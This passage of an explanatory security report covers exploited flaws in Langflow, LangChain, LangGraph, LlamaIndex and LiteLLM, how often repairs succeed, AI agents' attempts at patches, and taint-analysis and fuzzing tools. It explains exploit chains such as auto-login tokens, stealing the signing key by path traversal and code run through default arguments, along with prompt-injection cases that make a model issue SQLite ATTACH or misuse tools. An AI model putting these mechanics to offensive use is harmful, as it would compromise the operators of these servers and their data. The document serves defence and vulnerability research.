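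Attackers continued to exploit old flaws after fixes were available. VulnCheck's *Pwning the AI Stack* follows an attacker on one Langflow machine for two months. The attacker got in on 22 April 2026 through the flaw from 2025, which had been fixed about a year earlier. They started mining cryptocurrency on 29 May and switched off the machine's audit log on 10 June. On 23 June they exploited a second Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0769, and then used the machine to scan for other targets. Because the log was off, it would be hard to establish everything they read.

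Other attackers used CVE-2026-33017 to get keys for Amazon's cloud. VPN Central's *Hackers Exploit Langflow Flaw to Steal AWS Keys and Build NATS-Based Botnet* describes a campaign, observed by Sysdig, in which an attacker copied a server's environment variables and used the Amazon keys to explore the account. The attacker may also have wanted to run AI models at the account owner's expense. It is unclear whether the keys belonged to a real company or a decoy.

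In May 2026 CISA added CVE-2025-34291 to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. The flaw could let a hostile web page send requests to Langflow through a user's browser and run code on the server. Particle.news' *CISA Adds Langflow and Trend Micro Apex One to KEV* (2026) dates the entry to Friday 22 May, while *CISA adds Langflow, Trend Micro bugs to KEV* gives the Thursday. Particle.news also mentions security reports that link the attacks to MuddyWater, an Iranian hacking group. By 9 July the catalogue included another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-55255, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026).

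### A login that admitted everyone

Many Langflow servers required no password. Until version 1.13, the auto-login setting was on by default and signed in every visitor as a superuser, with full administrative rights. Auto-login is convenient on a developer's laptop, but on a server that strangers can reach, it gives them control of the builder.

IBM handles Langflow's vulnerability reports. Its *Security Bulletin* on CVE-2026-9103 says that anyone who could reach the auto-login address could get a superuser token that worked for 365 days. A token is text that a browser or program sends with each request to prove who is signed in.

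An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-9198 by using such a token to reach the code-checking endpoint that attackers had been using since 2025. The endpoint now required a login, but this did little to protect a server that gave a token to anyone who asked.

The code checker was dangerous because Python runs parts of a function while defining it. Suppose someone submits this function for checking:

```python
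def price(amount, discount=load_discount()):
    return amount - discount
```

If a function `price` gets its default discount from `load_discount()`, Python calls `load_discount()` when it defines `price`, even if nothing ever calls `price`. Langflow checked a user's code by running its definitions, so an attacker could run a command by putting it in a default value. A checker that only parsed the code into a syntax tree would not have run the command.

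IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) on this flaw is dated 2 July and recommends version 1.10.1. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-9198*, includes a CISA assessment from 17 July that lists exploitation as active, and shows that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 4 August. In *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore also warned of reported attacks.

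### A profile picture address that revealed the signing key

Langflow shows profile pictures on its login page, so the address that serves them has to work for people who haven't logged in. Versions before 1.7.1 took a folder name and a file name from the web request, added them to the path of the pictures folder, and opened the result without checking that it was still inside that folder. This path traversal flaw, CVE-2026-33497, let anyone read any file that Langflow could open, including `secret_key`, without logging in.

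That file holds the key Langflow uses to sign its login tokens. When Omar logs in, Langflow creates a token that identifies him and adds a signature calculated from the token's contents and the key. When he sends the token with a later request, Langflow checks the signature. If Omar changed his name in the token to the administrator's, the signature would no longer match. But anyone with the key can calculate a valid signature for any name, and so sign in as the administrator without a password.

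An attacker could then use whatever the builder was connected to, such as model accounts and databases. In this way, a flaw that only lets an attacker read files could lead to control of every workflow on the server.

CrowdSec collects attack reports from machines that run its security software. Its *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports that 275 internet addresses sent requests matching this attack from 19 to 31 August 2026. Most of the activity fell within four days. It peaked on 28 August, with 127 reports from 72 addresses, and dropped to 17 reports on 30 August.

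CrowdSec can't confirm that any of these attempts succeeded. The number of attackers was probably far below 275, because one person can rent many cloud servers. Of the 251 addresses that CrowdSec examined, 157 were in Amazon's data centres in Dublin. CrowdSec suggests that someone may have been collecting keys to use later, so the danger may have continued after the requests stopped.

GitHub published the advisory on 20 March, and a template for a popular scanning tool followed on 13 July. CrowdSec concludes that attackers took five months to act, but it might have missed earlier attempts because its detection rule for this flaw started only on 3 August.

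Langflow's first fix, in version 1.7.1, compared only the beginning of the path's text, as some of LangChain's checks did. Version 1.9.0 corrected this. Updating isn't enough if an attacker has already stolen the server's key, because the attacker can keep signing tokens until the operator replaces the key.

### What attackers were looking for

*Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 1 September that attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-0768, another flaw that let outsiders run Python without logging in. According to Forkast, the attackers searched environment variables and looked for the `secret_key` file. They could have used code execution for almost anything, so their choice suggests they valued the server mainly for its credentials.

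Forkast says that attackers had exploited one Langflow flaw before 2026 and that researchers have since found attacks on 11 more. It also reports more than 15,000 successful exploitation attempts across several related flaws. The number of victims may be lower, because an attacker can exploit the same server repeatedly. CISA's catalogue listed only six Langflow flaws at the end of October.

Exploiting Langflow has also become easier. In October, Metasploit, a free tool that packages known attacks for testing systems, gained six modules for Langflow. *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* (Ferris, 2026) reports that five of them cover critical code execution flaws. Operators can use the modules to test their own servers, but attackers can also use them instead of writing their own code.

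Attackers were apparently still exploiting the 2025 flaw in November 2026. According to social media posts collected by Intruder, someone exploited it on a VulnCheck decoy and looked for AI companies' keys, from an internet address that Microsoft had linked to a campaign run with AI agents. These posts are weak evidence, but they fit what Sysdig and Forkast reported earlier in the year.

### The login repair that was incomplete

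Langflow's developers tried several times to close the gaps in its login system. In August, IBM's *Security Bulletin* on a group of Langflow flaws described an earlier repair that was incomplete. Langflow can offer its workflows as tools to other AI programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The repair required an API key for a list of settings, but the list left out the default one. As a result, if a component called MCP Composer was enabled, Langflow treated callers without an account as the superuser.

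On 28 October IBM disclosed four more flaws in Langflow, one of which it described as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) summarises the bulletin. Two have a severity score of 9.8 and can be exploited without an account. CVE-2026-93680 lets an attacker bypass the login, and CVE-2026-110186 lets an attacker run code. Exploiting the other two requires an account. One lets a user with few rights make Langflow's built-in assistant produce code that runs commands on the server, and the other exposes poorly protected credentials.

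All Langflow versions from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 have these flaws. Langflow released 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 on the same day, 22 October, but only 1.13.0 fixes them, so an operator who updated to 1.12.8 would still be vulnerable. Version 1.13.0 also turns auto-login off by default, but IBM doesn't say whether earlier versions are safe with the setting off.

An existing Metasploit module for the login bypass connects to a Langflow server without credentials and lists the available tools, but doesn't run any code. Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *Langflow* on 3 November that nobody had reported attacks on the new flaws, but still advised operators of exposed servers to replace all the keys stored there.

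### Other ways to reach Langflow's data

Attackers can sometimes get private data from Langflow without running code or logging in as an administrator. IBM has disclosed several narrower flaws in Langflow that expose the same three kinds of data as the flaws in LangChain and LangGraph.

IBM's *Security Bulletin* on private workflows says that anyone with a job's identifier could follow a running workflow's progress without logging in. The updates could include a customer's prompts, the model's replies, retrieved documents and API keys, even if the owner had marked the workflow private. Another flaw, CVE-2026-7787, concerned stored history. AhnLab's *IBM Product Security Update Advisory* recommends version 1.9.2 for it and cites an IBM bulletin about access to session history through public workflows.

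Langflow's public workflows could also reveal keys. Before showing a public workflow to a visitor, Langflow removed stored secrets using a blocklist of common field names, such as those used for passwords. According to IBM, the blocklist missed several names, including `App-Key` and `JWT`, so a visitor who knew the identifiers of both the workflow and its owner could receive the secrets in those fields (CVE-2026-19300).

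Encryption didn't always protect stored keys well either. According to IBM's *Security Bulletin* on secret handling, when an operator supplied a secret of fewer than 32 characters, Langflow generated the encryption key with Python's ordinary random number generator. That generator isn't designed for cryptography, and someone who knows its starting point can predict its output.

Operators could turn on a setting meant to keep workflows away from the server's files. But IBM's *Security Bulletin* on file access says signed-in users could get around it, in one case by giving an absolute path for a file attached to a chat message. Python then dropped the permitted folder from the path, and the code that read the attachment didn't check the setting.

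Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) describes three more code execution flaws that IBM published on 24 August. One let users bypass a setting that disables custom components. Another affected servers that let outside agents use a workflow without logging in.

### LiteLLM and the stolen credentials

The two LiteLLM package incidents of 2026 began with stolen credentials rather than the coding flaws described so far, such as path traversal and unsafe deserialisation. Anyone who installed the malicious Python package from March, which Tokarev mentions, ran the attackers' credential-collecting code with their own program's permissions, no matter how carefully they had written that program.

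The October incident is the best-documented theft here because LiteLLM's own engineers traced it from beginning to end. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives their account. On 27 May an employee accidentally included the master key for a server that ran the company's agents in a change to a public GitHub repository. The company noticed quickly, removed the file from view and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

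On 10 October an attacker used it to get into the server. There they found a GitHub token that the agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited its permissions, so it gave the attacker full access to all of the organisation's repositories. Within hours the attacker had also stolen tokens from two engineers.

LiteLLM releases normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release on 21 October and the other to approve it.

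The malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, stole credentials and installed a backdoor. It was on PyPI, Python's public package index, for about an hour and three quarters before PyPI blocked it. LiteLLM's copies for Docker stayed online about 50 minutes longer.

The key would have been useless to the attacker in October if LiteLLM had cancelled it in May. A token that could only propose changes to one repository would also have limited the damage. But updating the gateway at the wrong moment would have left users worse off.

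Attackers have also exploited a flaw in LiteLLM's own code, separate from the two package incidents. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws in early September.

### How many servers are vulnerable

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how many LLM services on the public internet have known flaws. They began with 233 remotely exploitable flaws in 21 projects. For each project, they searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected services, for an identifying feature such as the title of the project's web page. The searches returned 353,211 matches, of which 63,243 responded when the team contacted them.

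The team then found out which version each service was running and compared it with the versions listed in advisories. They concluded that 28,870 services, or 45.6 percent, had at least one remotely exploitable flaw. Three products accounted for 91.6 percent of these:

| Product | What it does | Services that responded | Services with a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI | Provides a chat page | 15,873 | 12,097 (76%) |
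| Dify | Visual builder | 16,077 | 8,809 (55%) |
| Ollama | Runs models | 8,103 | 5,534 (68%) |
| All others | Various | 23,190 | 2,430 (10%) |

Outside the three largest groups, only about one service in ten had a known flaw, so the overall figure of 45.6 percent is a poor guide to any particular product.

Wang and colleagues didn't try to exploit the services, and a version number can make a server look vulnerable when its operator has switched off the faulty feature or put a separate login in front of it. The count also leaves out servers on private networks, which an attacker might reach through SSRF or a stolen employee account. Because the study dates from 2025, it can't measure exposure to the Langflow flaws published in 2026.

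Daily Security Review's *Langflow CVE-2026-5027* gives a more recent count of about 7,000 publicly accessible Langflow servers. It reports attacks through a path traversal flaw that let outsiders write files, which they could use to run code. It also reports that version 1.10.0 fixed the flaw. Some of those servers may not have been running a vulnerable version.

### Attacks on LangChain and LangGraph

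Scans like these can't detect LangChain or LangGraph inside an application. Open WebUI and Langflow report their versions at a fixed web address, but the kettle shop's assistant has its own web page, which doesn't show that the program behind it imports langchain-core. Even if a scan could identify the version, it couldn't determine whether the shop's code made a flaw reachable.

An attacker with a Langflow exploit can send the same request to thousands of servers. To exploit LangChain's prompt loader, an attacker first has to find an exposed application and then adapt the attack to it. This probably makes mass attacks on the libraries less attractive, though an attacker targeting one particular company may make the effort.

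The evidence in earlier sections on the main LangChain and LangGraph flaws consists of demonstrations by researchers such as Porat and Tokarev. LangChain has said it has no evidence of attacks through the file-search or LangSmith Studio flaws.

That is only mildly reassuring, because LangChain can watch for attacks on its own cloud service but can't see requests to programs that other companies build with its libraries. Decoys don't make up for this, since a copy of Langflow attracts people looking for Langflow, and there is no standard LangChain application to imitate. If an attacker took the kettle shop's model key through an old version of langchain-core, the shop might notice only an unusually large bill, replace the key, and never find out which flaw had exposed it.

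## Why do the same flaws return, and which repairs hold?

GitHub published advisories for four sets of path traversal flaws in LangChain between 2024 and June 2026, and researchers keep finding new ways to make Langflow run a stranger's Python code. Four explanations are plausible. Convenience functions accept a file path, a saved object or part of a query as if it were ordinary data. Developers choose default settings that suit prototypes. Volunteers write many of the integrations. Library and application developers disagree about who should prevent the damage. The evidence for the first explanation is strongest in the libraries, and the evidence for the second is strongest in Langflow.

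### Functions that treat ordinary text as something more

In Python, a file name is a string whether the kettle shop's developer or Dana typed it. LangChain's prompt loader opened whatever file a configuration string named. Its object loader created an object from a dictionary, and LangGraph inserted a filter name into an SQL query. A developer who called these functions had little reason to think the argument needed checking.

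Shen and colleagues traced 33 of their 221 flaws to unchecked file paths and other resource locations that outsiders could supply through the user interface. In another 67, a tool received unchecked text from the model or the user. Together, these two groups account for 100 flaws, or 45 percent. Convenience functions can't explain all the flaws, since in another 34 the program failed to check a user's permissions.

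The mistake returns within one library because each function needs its own check. In *docs*, a proposed addition to LangChain's code repository, Kennedy (2026) drafted threat models for two LangChain packages, listing what each package has to protect and from whom. According to the draft, langchain-core has a shared function that rejects private network addresses but can't ensure that other code calls it before fetching a page. Anyone who writes a new loader has to remember to use it.

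The April 2026 draft also noted that LangChain's file search could follow symbolic links out of its permitted folder. The June advisory apparently included this flaw. LangChain's developers already knew about this kind of mistake from repairing the prompt loader in March, but the file search still had it.

### Defaults that suit a laptop

Langflow's auto-login setting made every visitor a superuser until October 2026, though the project had an earlier chance to change this. Version 1.5, released in 2025, began requiring an API key for API requests. But it also turned on a setting that skipped this requirement when auto-login was on, so that users wouldn't have to change existing workflows. Langflow planned to remove that setting in version 1.6. It still documents the setting for version 1.13, where it is off by default, and now promises to remove it "in a future release".

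The auto-login default made other flaws easier to exploit. An attacker needed the identifier of a public workflow to use CVE-2026-33017, the code execution flaw that attackers exploited within 20 hours. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* explains that on a server with auto-login, an attacker without an account could meet every requirement, starting by requesting a login token from the server.

Changing a default can disrupt existing users, which helps to explain the delay. Langflow lists the new login requirement in version 1.13 as a breaking change. Operators who upgrade without preparing may be locked out, because Langflow had generated a password for the account but never displayed it. To get back in, they have to turn auto-login on again temporarily.

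The change also leaves some servers exposed. A settings file that explicitly turns auto-login on overrides the new default. And turning auto-login off doesn't cancel sessions or API keys that Langflow has already issued. The superuser tokens that IBM described are valid for a year, so one that an attacker obtained in June 2026 might work until June 2027 unless the operator replaces the key used to sign it.

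Langflow also continues to accept requests from any website by default and lets them include the user's login details, although its documentation warns that this can be a security risk on live servers.

Default settings explain less about the flaws in LangChain and LangGraph. LangChain's object loader read environment variables by default, but no setting caused the path traversal flaw in its prompt loader or the SQL injection flaw in LangGraph's checkpointer.

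### Integrations that volunteers write

LangChain and LlamaIndex work with dozens of databases, and each needs its own code for storing and searching data. When different people write that code, each can make the same mistake of pasting a filter into a query.

OSV's *GHSA-v3c8-3pr6-gr7p* (2025) describes SQL injection in several of LlamaIndex's vector database integrations, with a CVSS score of 9.8. In December 2025 someone reported to huntr that LlamaIndex's PostgreSQL integration had a similar flaw in the names of metadata filters. LangGraph had fixed the same kind of mistake in its SQLite checkpointer that month. Huntr lists the LlamaIndex report as "informative", a label for reports that it doesn't treat as valid vulnerabilities, so the listing doesn't prove that the flaw was real.

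Researchers may also have less reason to examine code maintained by volunteers. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2026, LangChain accepts reports about langchain-community but offers no bounties for them, because the community maintains that package.

However, the three flaws that Tokarev described were in langchain-core and LangGraph, which LangChain maintains itself. So was the faulty `load_chain` function from 2024. Having many integrations creates more places for a mistake that LangChain's own developers also make.

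### The dispute over responsibility

In 2024 a Langflow developer declined to change a component that let users run Python (CVE-2024-42835). Shen and colleagues quote the developer as saying that even a sandbox wouldn't keep malicious users out because "there are too many ways to escape it". The developer wrote that administrators should know this and shouldn't let clients run code. The LlamaIndex developer who expected text-to-SQL to always be open to exploits made a similar argument about the people who build applications with it.

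MetaGPT's developers gave a different reason. MetaGPT is an agent that writes software, and it has to run its programs to test them. A useful program may need to delete files, so if MetaGPT blocked deletion, it couldn't test a disk-cleaning tool.

Langflow still takes this position. Its *Security* page describes the interface as a "code execution platform" with full access to the server's files and network. Langflow doesn't isolate users from each other, and its access controls are designed "for usability, not security enforcement". Operators who serve several customers have to separate them some other way, such as by running a separate Langflow process for each.

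There is a good argument for this division of duties. Only the kettle shop knows which of its tables are private and that thread 2 belongs to Omar, and LlamaIndex and LangGraph have no way to determine either.

Shen and colleagues reply that many users lack the expertise to configure such features safely and may put convenience first. LangChain, for example, suggests that developers who connect a model to files or databases consult their company's security team, but the kettle shop's owner doesn't have one.

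Langflow's own flaws also weaken its argument. An administrator can keep strangers from running code only if the server requires a login, and by default Langflow didn't require one. Some administrators who chose their own superuser name and password were exposed too. According to IBM, a flaw tracked as CVE-2026-13446 made Langflow set up a built-in superuser name and password at startup anyway.

Even LangChain's own developers have disagreed about what users can be expected to know. Kennedy's draft said that people who choose Jinja2 templates accept the remaining risk that an attacker might escape the sandbox. A colleague reviewing it objected that the sandbox "isn't that sandboxed" and that most users didn't know this. The draft also called the "core" allowlist the correct choice for loading untrusted data. A month later, LangChain's advisory told developers never to load objects from requests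 or chat messages.

The fairest way to divide responsibility is to assign each check to whoever has the information it requires. LangChain can check that a path stays inside a folder without any information about the application, so that check belongs in the library. The application has to check who owns a conversation thread. Operators have to isolate features that run arbitrary code, but they can reasonably expect those features to be off by default.

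### What the security policies exclude

LangChain's current policy for its open-source projects focuses on flaws in default behaviour and common configurations. It excludes flaws in the application developer's own code, archived repositories, deprecated functions, and configurations where the developer has relaxed a secure default.

Prompt injection counts here only if it helps an attacker exploit a flaw in the framework's code. If a hostile product review made a kettle shop's model write a dictionary marked as a serialized LangChain object, and LangChain's loader replaced it with an API key, that would count because the loader is at fault. It would not count if the review persuaded the model to approve a refund with a tool that worked as intended.

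Some of these exclusions cover code that people still run. LangChain has deprecated the old prompt-loading functions but plans to keep them until version 2.0.0. The policy would exclude a report of a way around their path check, although LangChain could still choose to fix the flaw. Similarly, a developer who turns on `allow_dangerous_requests` relaxes a secure default, which moves the risk from LangChain to the developer.

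LlamaIndex's security policy covers the core package and most integrations but excludes experimental code, according to the best available copy, which is from a repository archived in March 2025. The project may have changed the policy since. Reports about experimental code "will be marked as interesting or waste of time" and published without a bounty. LangChain used the same sentence about its own experimental package in 2024.

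A narrow policy can save developers from many weak reports. LangChain's current programme has accepted 25 of 190 submissions. But developers may also dismiss a warning that deserved more attention. In July 2024 someone told huntr that a malicious JSON file could run commands through LangChain's `load_prompt`, but the report wasn't accepted. It described a different effect from the path traversal that Tokarev reported in the same function 17 months later, so it may have been wrong, but both problems involved trusting a configuration file.

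### How quickly developers respond, and how often repairs work

Of the 221 flaws that Shen and colleagues tracked, developers addressed 133 (60.2 percent) within 60 days, another 26 later, and 62 not at all. Developers ignored or disputed the report in 52 of those 62 cases, and acknowledged a risk but changed nothing in the other ten. Most of those ten involved unchecked model output that reached a tool.

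The repaired flaws took a median of 11 days to fix, and the slowest took 209. Users can be exposed for longer than a repair takes. LangChain fixed the missing escape in its saved objects 19 days after Porat reported it, but the bug had been there for two and a half years. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues measured from the release of the first vulnerable version, and found a median of 41 days for applications and 398.5 days for inference packages. When an advisory didn't identify that version, they assumed the flaw had existed since the project began, so some of their times may be too long.

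Some reports also go unanswered for months. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow eval_custom_component_code Eval Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders run code in Langflow without logging in. The organisation, which buys and reports vulnerabilities, told Langflow about the flaw on 18 July 2025 and asked for updates in September and October. It published the flaw on 9 January 2026 as a "0Day", meaning it had no fix.

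Attempted repairs often failed:

| Result | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Attackers can no longer exploit the flaw | 104 |
| Attackers can exploit it only if the user configures the software badly | 12 |
| Attackers can still exploit it after an attempted repair | 43 |
| Developers attempted no repair | 62 |

Shen and colleagues count the first two groups as effective, which gives 116 of 159 attempted repairs, or 73 percent. Twelve of those 116 depend on correct configuration, so they may protect an experienced administrator but not the kettle shop's owner. Counting those 12 as failures lowers the success rate to 65 percent.

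Developers most often filtered or checked the input, which they did for 93 flaws. They replaced the faulty code with a safer design for 34, added a warning for 25, removed the feature for 13, moved it to an experimental package for 12, and isolated it for two. They sometimes combined these methods.

Of the 43 failed repairs, 24 used incomplete filters and 17 relied only on warnings or on moving the code. Shen and colleagues don't give a success rate for each method, but by their totals, at least 26 percent of the repairs that used a filter failed, as did at least 46 percent of those that used a warning or moved the code. That leaves at most two failures among all the flaws that developers handled by replacing, removing or isolating the code without also using a filter.

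This doesn't prove that replacement works better, because developers may have replaced code mainly where it was easy. Flaws that let unchecked model output reach a tool are especially hard to fix. Of the 52 such flaws, 24 (46 percent) were still exploitable after an attempted repair, compared with 19 of the other 169 (11 percent). The best-documented example is LangChain's PALChain, whose filter researchers bypassed repeatedly.

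Moving vulnerable code out of a supported library helps new users avoid it but doesn't repair it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-398* (2026) describes an SQL injection flaw in a LlamaIndex package that could let an attacker run code through the PostgreSQL database. LlamaIndex treated the flaw as resolved after it ended official support and moved the package to a branch called `stale_packages`, but anyone who had already installed the package still had the flaw.

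### Can AI agents write the repairs?

In a May 2026 study, Ma and colleagues tested whether AI coding agents could repair the flaws in their collection. They tried all 20 combinations of five repair tools (OpenHands, SWE-agent, Aider, AutoCodeRover and Agentless) and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5). The team compared two groups of flaws from 2023 to 2025: 41 that need a model and 75 ordinary ones.

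Each agent received the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw, without any hints from the real repair. The team tested each agent's patch against several versions of the attack and checked that the software's normal features still worked. To get consistent results, they replayed fixed examples of hostile model output instead of calling a live model. A patch had to pass every test to count as a success.

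On average, the combinations of tool and model repaired 25.8 percent of the model-dependent flaws and 36.6 percent of the ordinary ones. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41 model-dependent flaws. GPT-4o, the oldest model, repaired only three with either OpenHands or SWE-agent. Averaged over the five tools, GPT-4o repaired about 10 percent and GPT-5.2-Codex about 36 percent. Models have improved since the study, so current ones would probably do better.

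The agents did best on flaws in how a program parses the model's output or uses it to select a function. They repaired about 55 percent of these on average, but the collection has only three. They repaired about 34 percent of the flaws where the program runs code that the model wrote, and about 12 percent where it runs a query that the model wrote. Ma and colleagues suggest that calls to `exec` or `eval` are easier to find. The agents did worst on unsafe display of the model's output, where 15 of the 20 combinations repaired nothing. But there were only four such flaws, and two of the tools could attempt just two of them because they support only Python.

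Model-dependent flaws also needed larger repairs. The developers' own patches changed a median of 43 lines, compared with 14 for ordinary flaws. Ma and colleagues tested whether programming language, severity, year and choice of agent could explain the difference in repair success. After they adjusted for all four, the odds of a successful repair were still about 22 percent lower for model-dependent flaws. They give no margin of error for this estimate, so chance might account for some of the gap.

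Adding up the results for all five tools gives 571 failed attempts on the model-dependent flaws:

| What went wrong | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The patch kept normal features working but left an attack open | 219 |
| The patch stopped the attacks but broke a normal feature | 120 |
| The agent produced no usable patch | 102 |
| The agent changed the wrong part of the code | 88 |
| The patched software didn't build | 87 |
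| The patch failed both kinds of test | 53 |

The categories overlap, so the numbers add up to more than 571. In the first two rows, the agent achieved only one of its two goals. Those rows account for 72.3 percent of the failed attempts that produced a patch.

### Blocking words or controlling the action

Ma and colleagues examined one failed patch for a LlamaIndex component that used a model to write SQLite queries. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1555* (2026), an attacker could use prompt injection to make the database create files on the server. The attack relied on SQLite's `ATTACH` command, which opens another database file and creates it if it doesn't exist.

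The agent's patch rejected any query that contained a dangerous word, which also blocked harmless queries. If the kettle shop's database had a column called `attach` that listed which lid fits each kettle, the patch would have rejected every query that named it.

LlamaIndex's developers used SQLite's authoriser instead. As SQLite prepares a query, it asks this function whether to permit each action, such as reading a column or attaching a file. The developers' version refuses dangerous actions. A stricter version for the kettle shop could permit only reading:

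```python
ALLOWED = {sqlite3.SQLITE_SELECT, sqlite3.SQLITE_READ}

def authorise(action, *details):
    if action in ALLOWED:
        return sqlite3.SQLITE_OK
    return sqlite3.SQLITE_DENY

db.set_authorizer(authorise)
```

SQLite runs a query about a column named `attach` because the query only reads data, but it refuses the `ATTACH` command however the model writes it. It also refuses functions such as `sum` until the developer permits them.

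The other failed patch was for ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat page that displayed HTML from the model without cleaning it, so an attacker's script could run in a user's browser. The agent cleaned messages in the code that normally prepares them, but messages the program had already wrapped for display skipped that code, so one attack still worked. The developers instead cleaned the text at the last step before display, which every message passes through.

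A repair in LangChain, LangGraph or Langflow removes the cause of a flaw if the dangerous operation can no longer treat an outsider's data as a path, a command or an object. If the repair only checks for bad inputs and leaves the operation as powerful as before, an attacker can look for an input that the developer missed.

| Kind of repair | Example | What an outsider can still do |
|---|---|---|
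| Removes the cause | Use query parameters for filter values | Supply a value that the database only compares with stored text |
| Limits the operation | Check a file's real location, or permit only listed classes | Open any file in the folder, or create any permitted object |
| Blocks known inputs | Search model-written Python for forbidden names | Write the same attack in another way |
| Asks the developer to accept the risk | Require `allow_dangerous_requests` | Everything, once the setting is on |
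| Moves the code | Put it in an experimental package | Everything, in applications that still use it |

Limiting an operation is often the best available repair because the application can't work without that operation. An assistant that answers questions from a database, for example, has to run some queries. How well the limits work depends on what they permit. LangChain's list of permitted classes protected applications only after the library's older features stopped permitting every class.

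Even a good repair fails if some data can bypass it. Strangers could run code through Langflow's component editor (CVE-2026-8057) because Langflow executed parts of a component while checking it. IBM says the repair compares hashes of components' code and adds settings that restrict who can create components. But Rapid7's *CVE-2026-9135* describes code that ran on the server despite those restrictions, because users could put it in fields that Langflow didn't check.

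Langflow has also made some of its protections optional and left them off by default. Its *release notes* describe a setting that disables custom components, and Langflow says that since version 1.10 operators can instead let only superusers create them. Lahav, a researcher at the security company Rubrik, found that anyone could also run code without an account through the shareable pages where visitors try out a workflow.

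Langflow's built-in assistant had a similar flaw because it ran model-written code while checking it. GCVE's *GHSA-V8HW-MH8C-JXFC* recommends removing all execution from the checking step. Langflow could still parse the code, but it would have to drop checks that depend on running it, such as whether a component starts correctly, or move them to a sandbox separate from the main server.

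## How can developers find these flaws before attackers do?

Comparing installed versions with published advisories finds only flaws that someone has already reported. To find unreported flaws, developers can analyse their code or attack a test copy of their application. Since 2024, researchers have built tools that do one or both, and these are best at finding places where a program runs code or commands from a model. None of the five tools described here has been shown to catch a missing ownership check, which a developer can find in a few minutes with two test accounts.

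### Taint analysis

Taint analysis follows untrusted data through a program's code without running it. The developer, or the analysis tool, lists the sources where such data enters and the sinks where it could do harm. These three lines from the kettle shop contain one of each:

```python
name = request.json["file"]              # source
path = "/srv/kettle/uploads/" + name
text = open(path).read()                 # sink
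```

The analyser marks `name` as tainted because it came from a customer's request. `path` contains `name`, so it becomes tainted too. The last line passes `path` to `open` with no check beforehand, so the analyser reports a possible path traversal flaw.

The list also includes functions that make data safe. If the program first confirmed that the file's real location was inside `uploads`, the analyser would remove the mark and report nothing.

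An analyser that treats a program's safety checks as reliable can miss flaws in them. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues) describes such a flaw in gpt-engineer, an agent that edits code. The program checked that every path began with its workspace folder before it resolved any `..` in the path, so the agent could still write elsewhere.

### What a model call hides

Dana doesn't normally supply a bare file name. She types a sentence, and the model picks out the name:

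```python
message = request.json["message"]        # source
name = ask_model("Which file does this customer mean? " + message)
```

An analyser follows data through an ordinary function by reading the function's code. Here the model produces the reply, and no code shows how that reply depends on the message. The model might copy Dana's words, summarise them or ignore them. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the widely used analysers CodeQL and Semgrep don't treat model replies as a source, so they lose track of the data at this line.

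A simple remedy is to mark every model reply as tainted, meaning an attacker may control it, but this can raise many false alarms. Xu and colleagues tried it on 62 Python files, pairing each piece of text that went into a prompt with each sink (an operation that is dangerous if an attacker controls its input) in the same file. Reviewers judged that an attacker could reach the sink in 110 of the 353 pairs. Marking every reply as tainted caught all 110 but also raised 243 false alarms.

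Their own method, PRISM, first has three models label what happened to each piece of text in the reply, such as "copied", "summarised" or "ignored". It drops any text that left no trace. For the rest, a model reads the code to judge whether the reply reaches the sink. The best version caught about 103 of the 110 pairs with about 39 false alarms, going by the published percentages. (The paper's error analysis gives 17 misses and 17 false alarms, which doesn't fit those percentages.)

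The labels probably account for only a small part of the improvement. In the team's full collection of 8,119 examples, 7 percent of the inserted texts left no trace, so most of the false alarms must have disappeared when the model read the code. The labels also describe replies to ordinary inputs, whereas an attacker writes text that the model is meant to obey. Reviewers judged four of the 30 pairs labeled "ignored" to be dangerous.

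Another option is to treat the prompt itself as a sink. Psalm's *TaintedLlmPrompt* check for PHP warns when a user's text can reach a model's prompt. In a chat assistant, every message reaches the prompt, so the check would mostly flag normal operation. It is more useful for prompts that the developer believed contained no outside text.

### Five tools and how they work

LLMSmith, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, starts from three functions that run code or commands and works backwards through their callers until it reaches a function that application developers use. A person then checks whether an outsider could control what gets run. LLMSmith is fast enough for large libraries because it doesn't follow data. It searched 11 frameworks in about 20 seconds, while an existing tool failed to finish analyzing LangChain or LlamaIndex within a day.

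Liu, Zhang and colleagues presented AgentFuzz in *Make Agent Defeat Agent* at USENIX Security 2025. It uses fuzzing, which means sending a running program many generated inputs and watching for faults. Ordinary fuzzers favour inputs that reach new lines of code. *VeriGrey* (2026) points out that this is a weak guide for agents, because the same code can behave very differently depending on the model's output.

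AgentFuzz therefore has a model write prompts based on the names of the functions that lead to a sink. It then scores each prompt on its meaning and on how close it got to the sink, and rewrites the promising ones. Once a prompt reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless marker, such as a command to print the number 1, and checks whether the marker gets there too.

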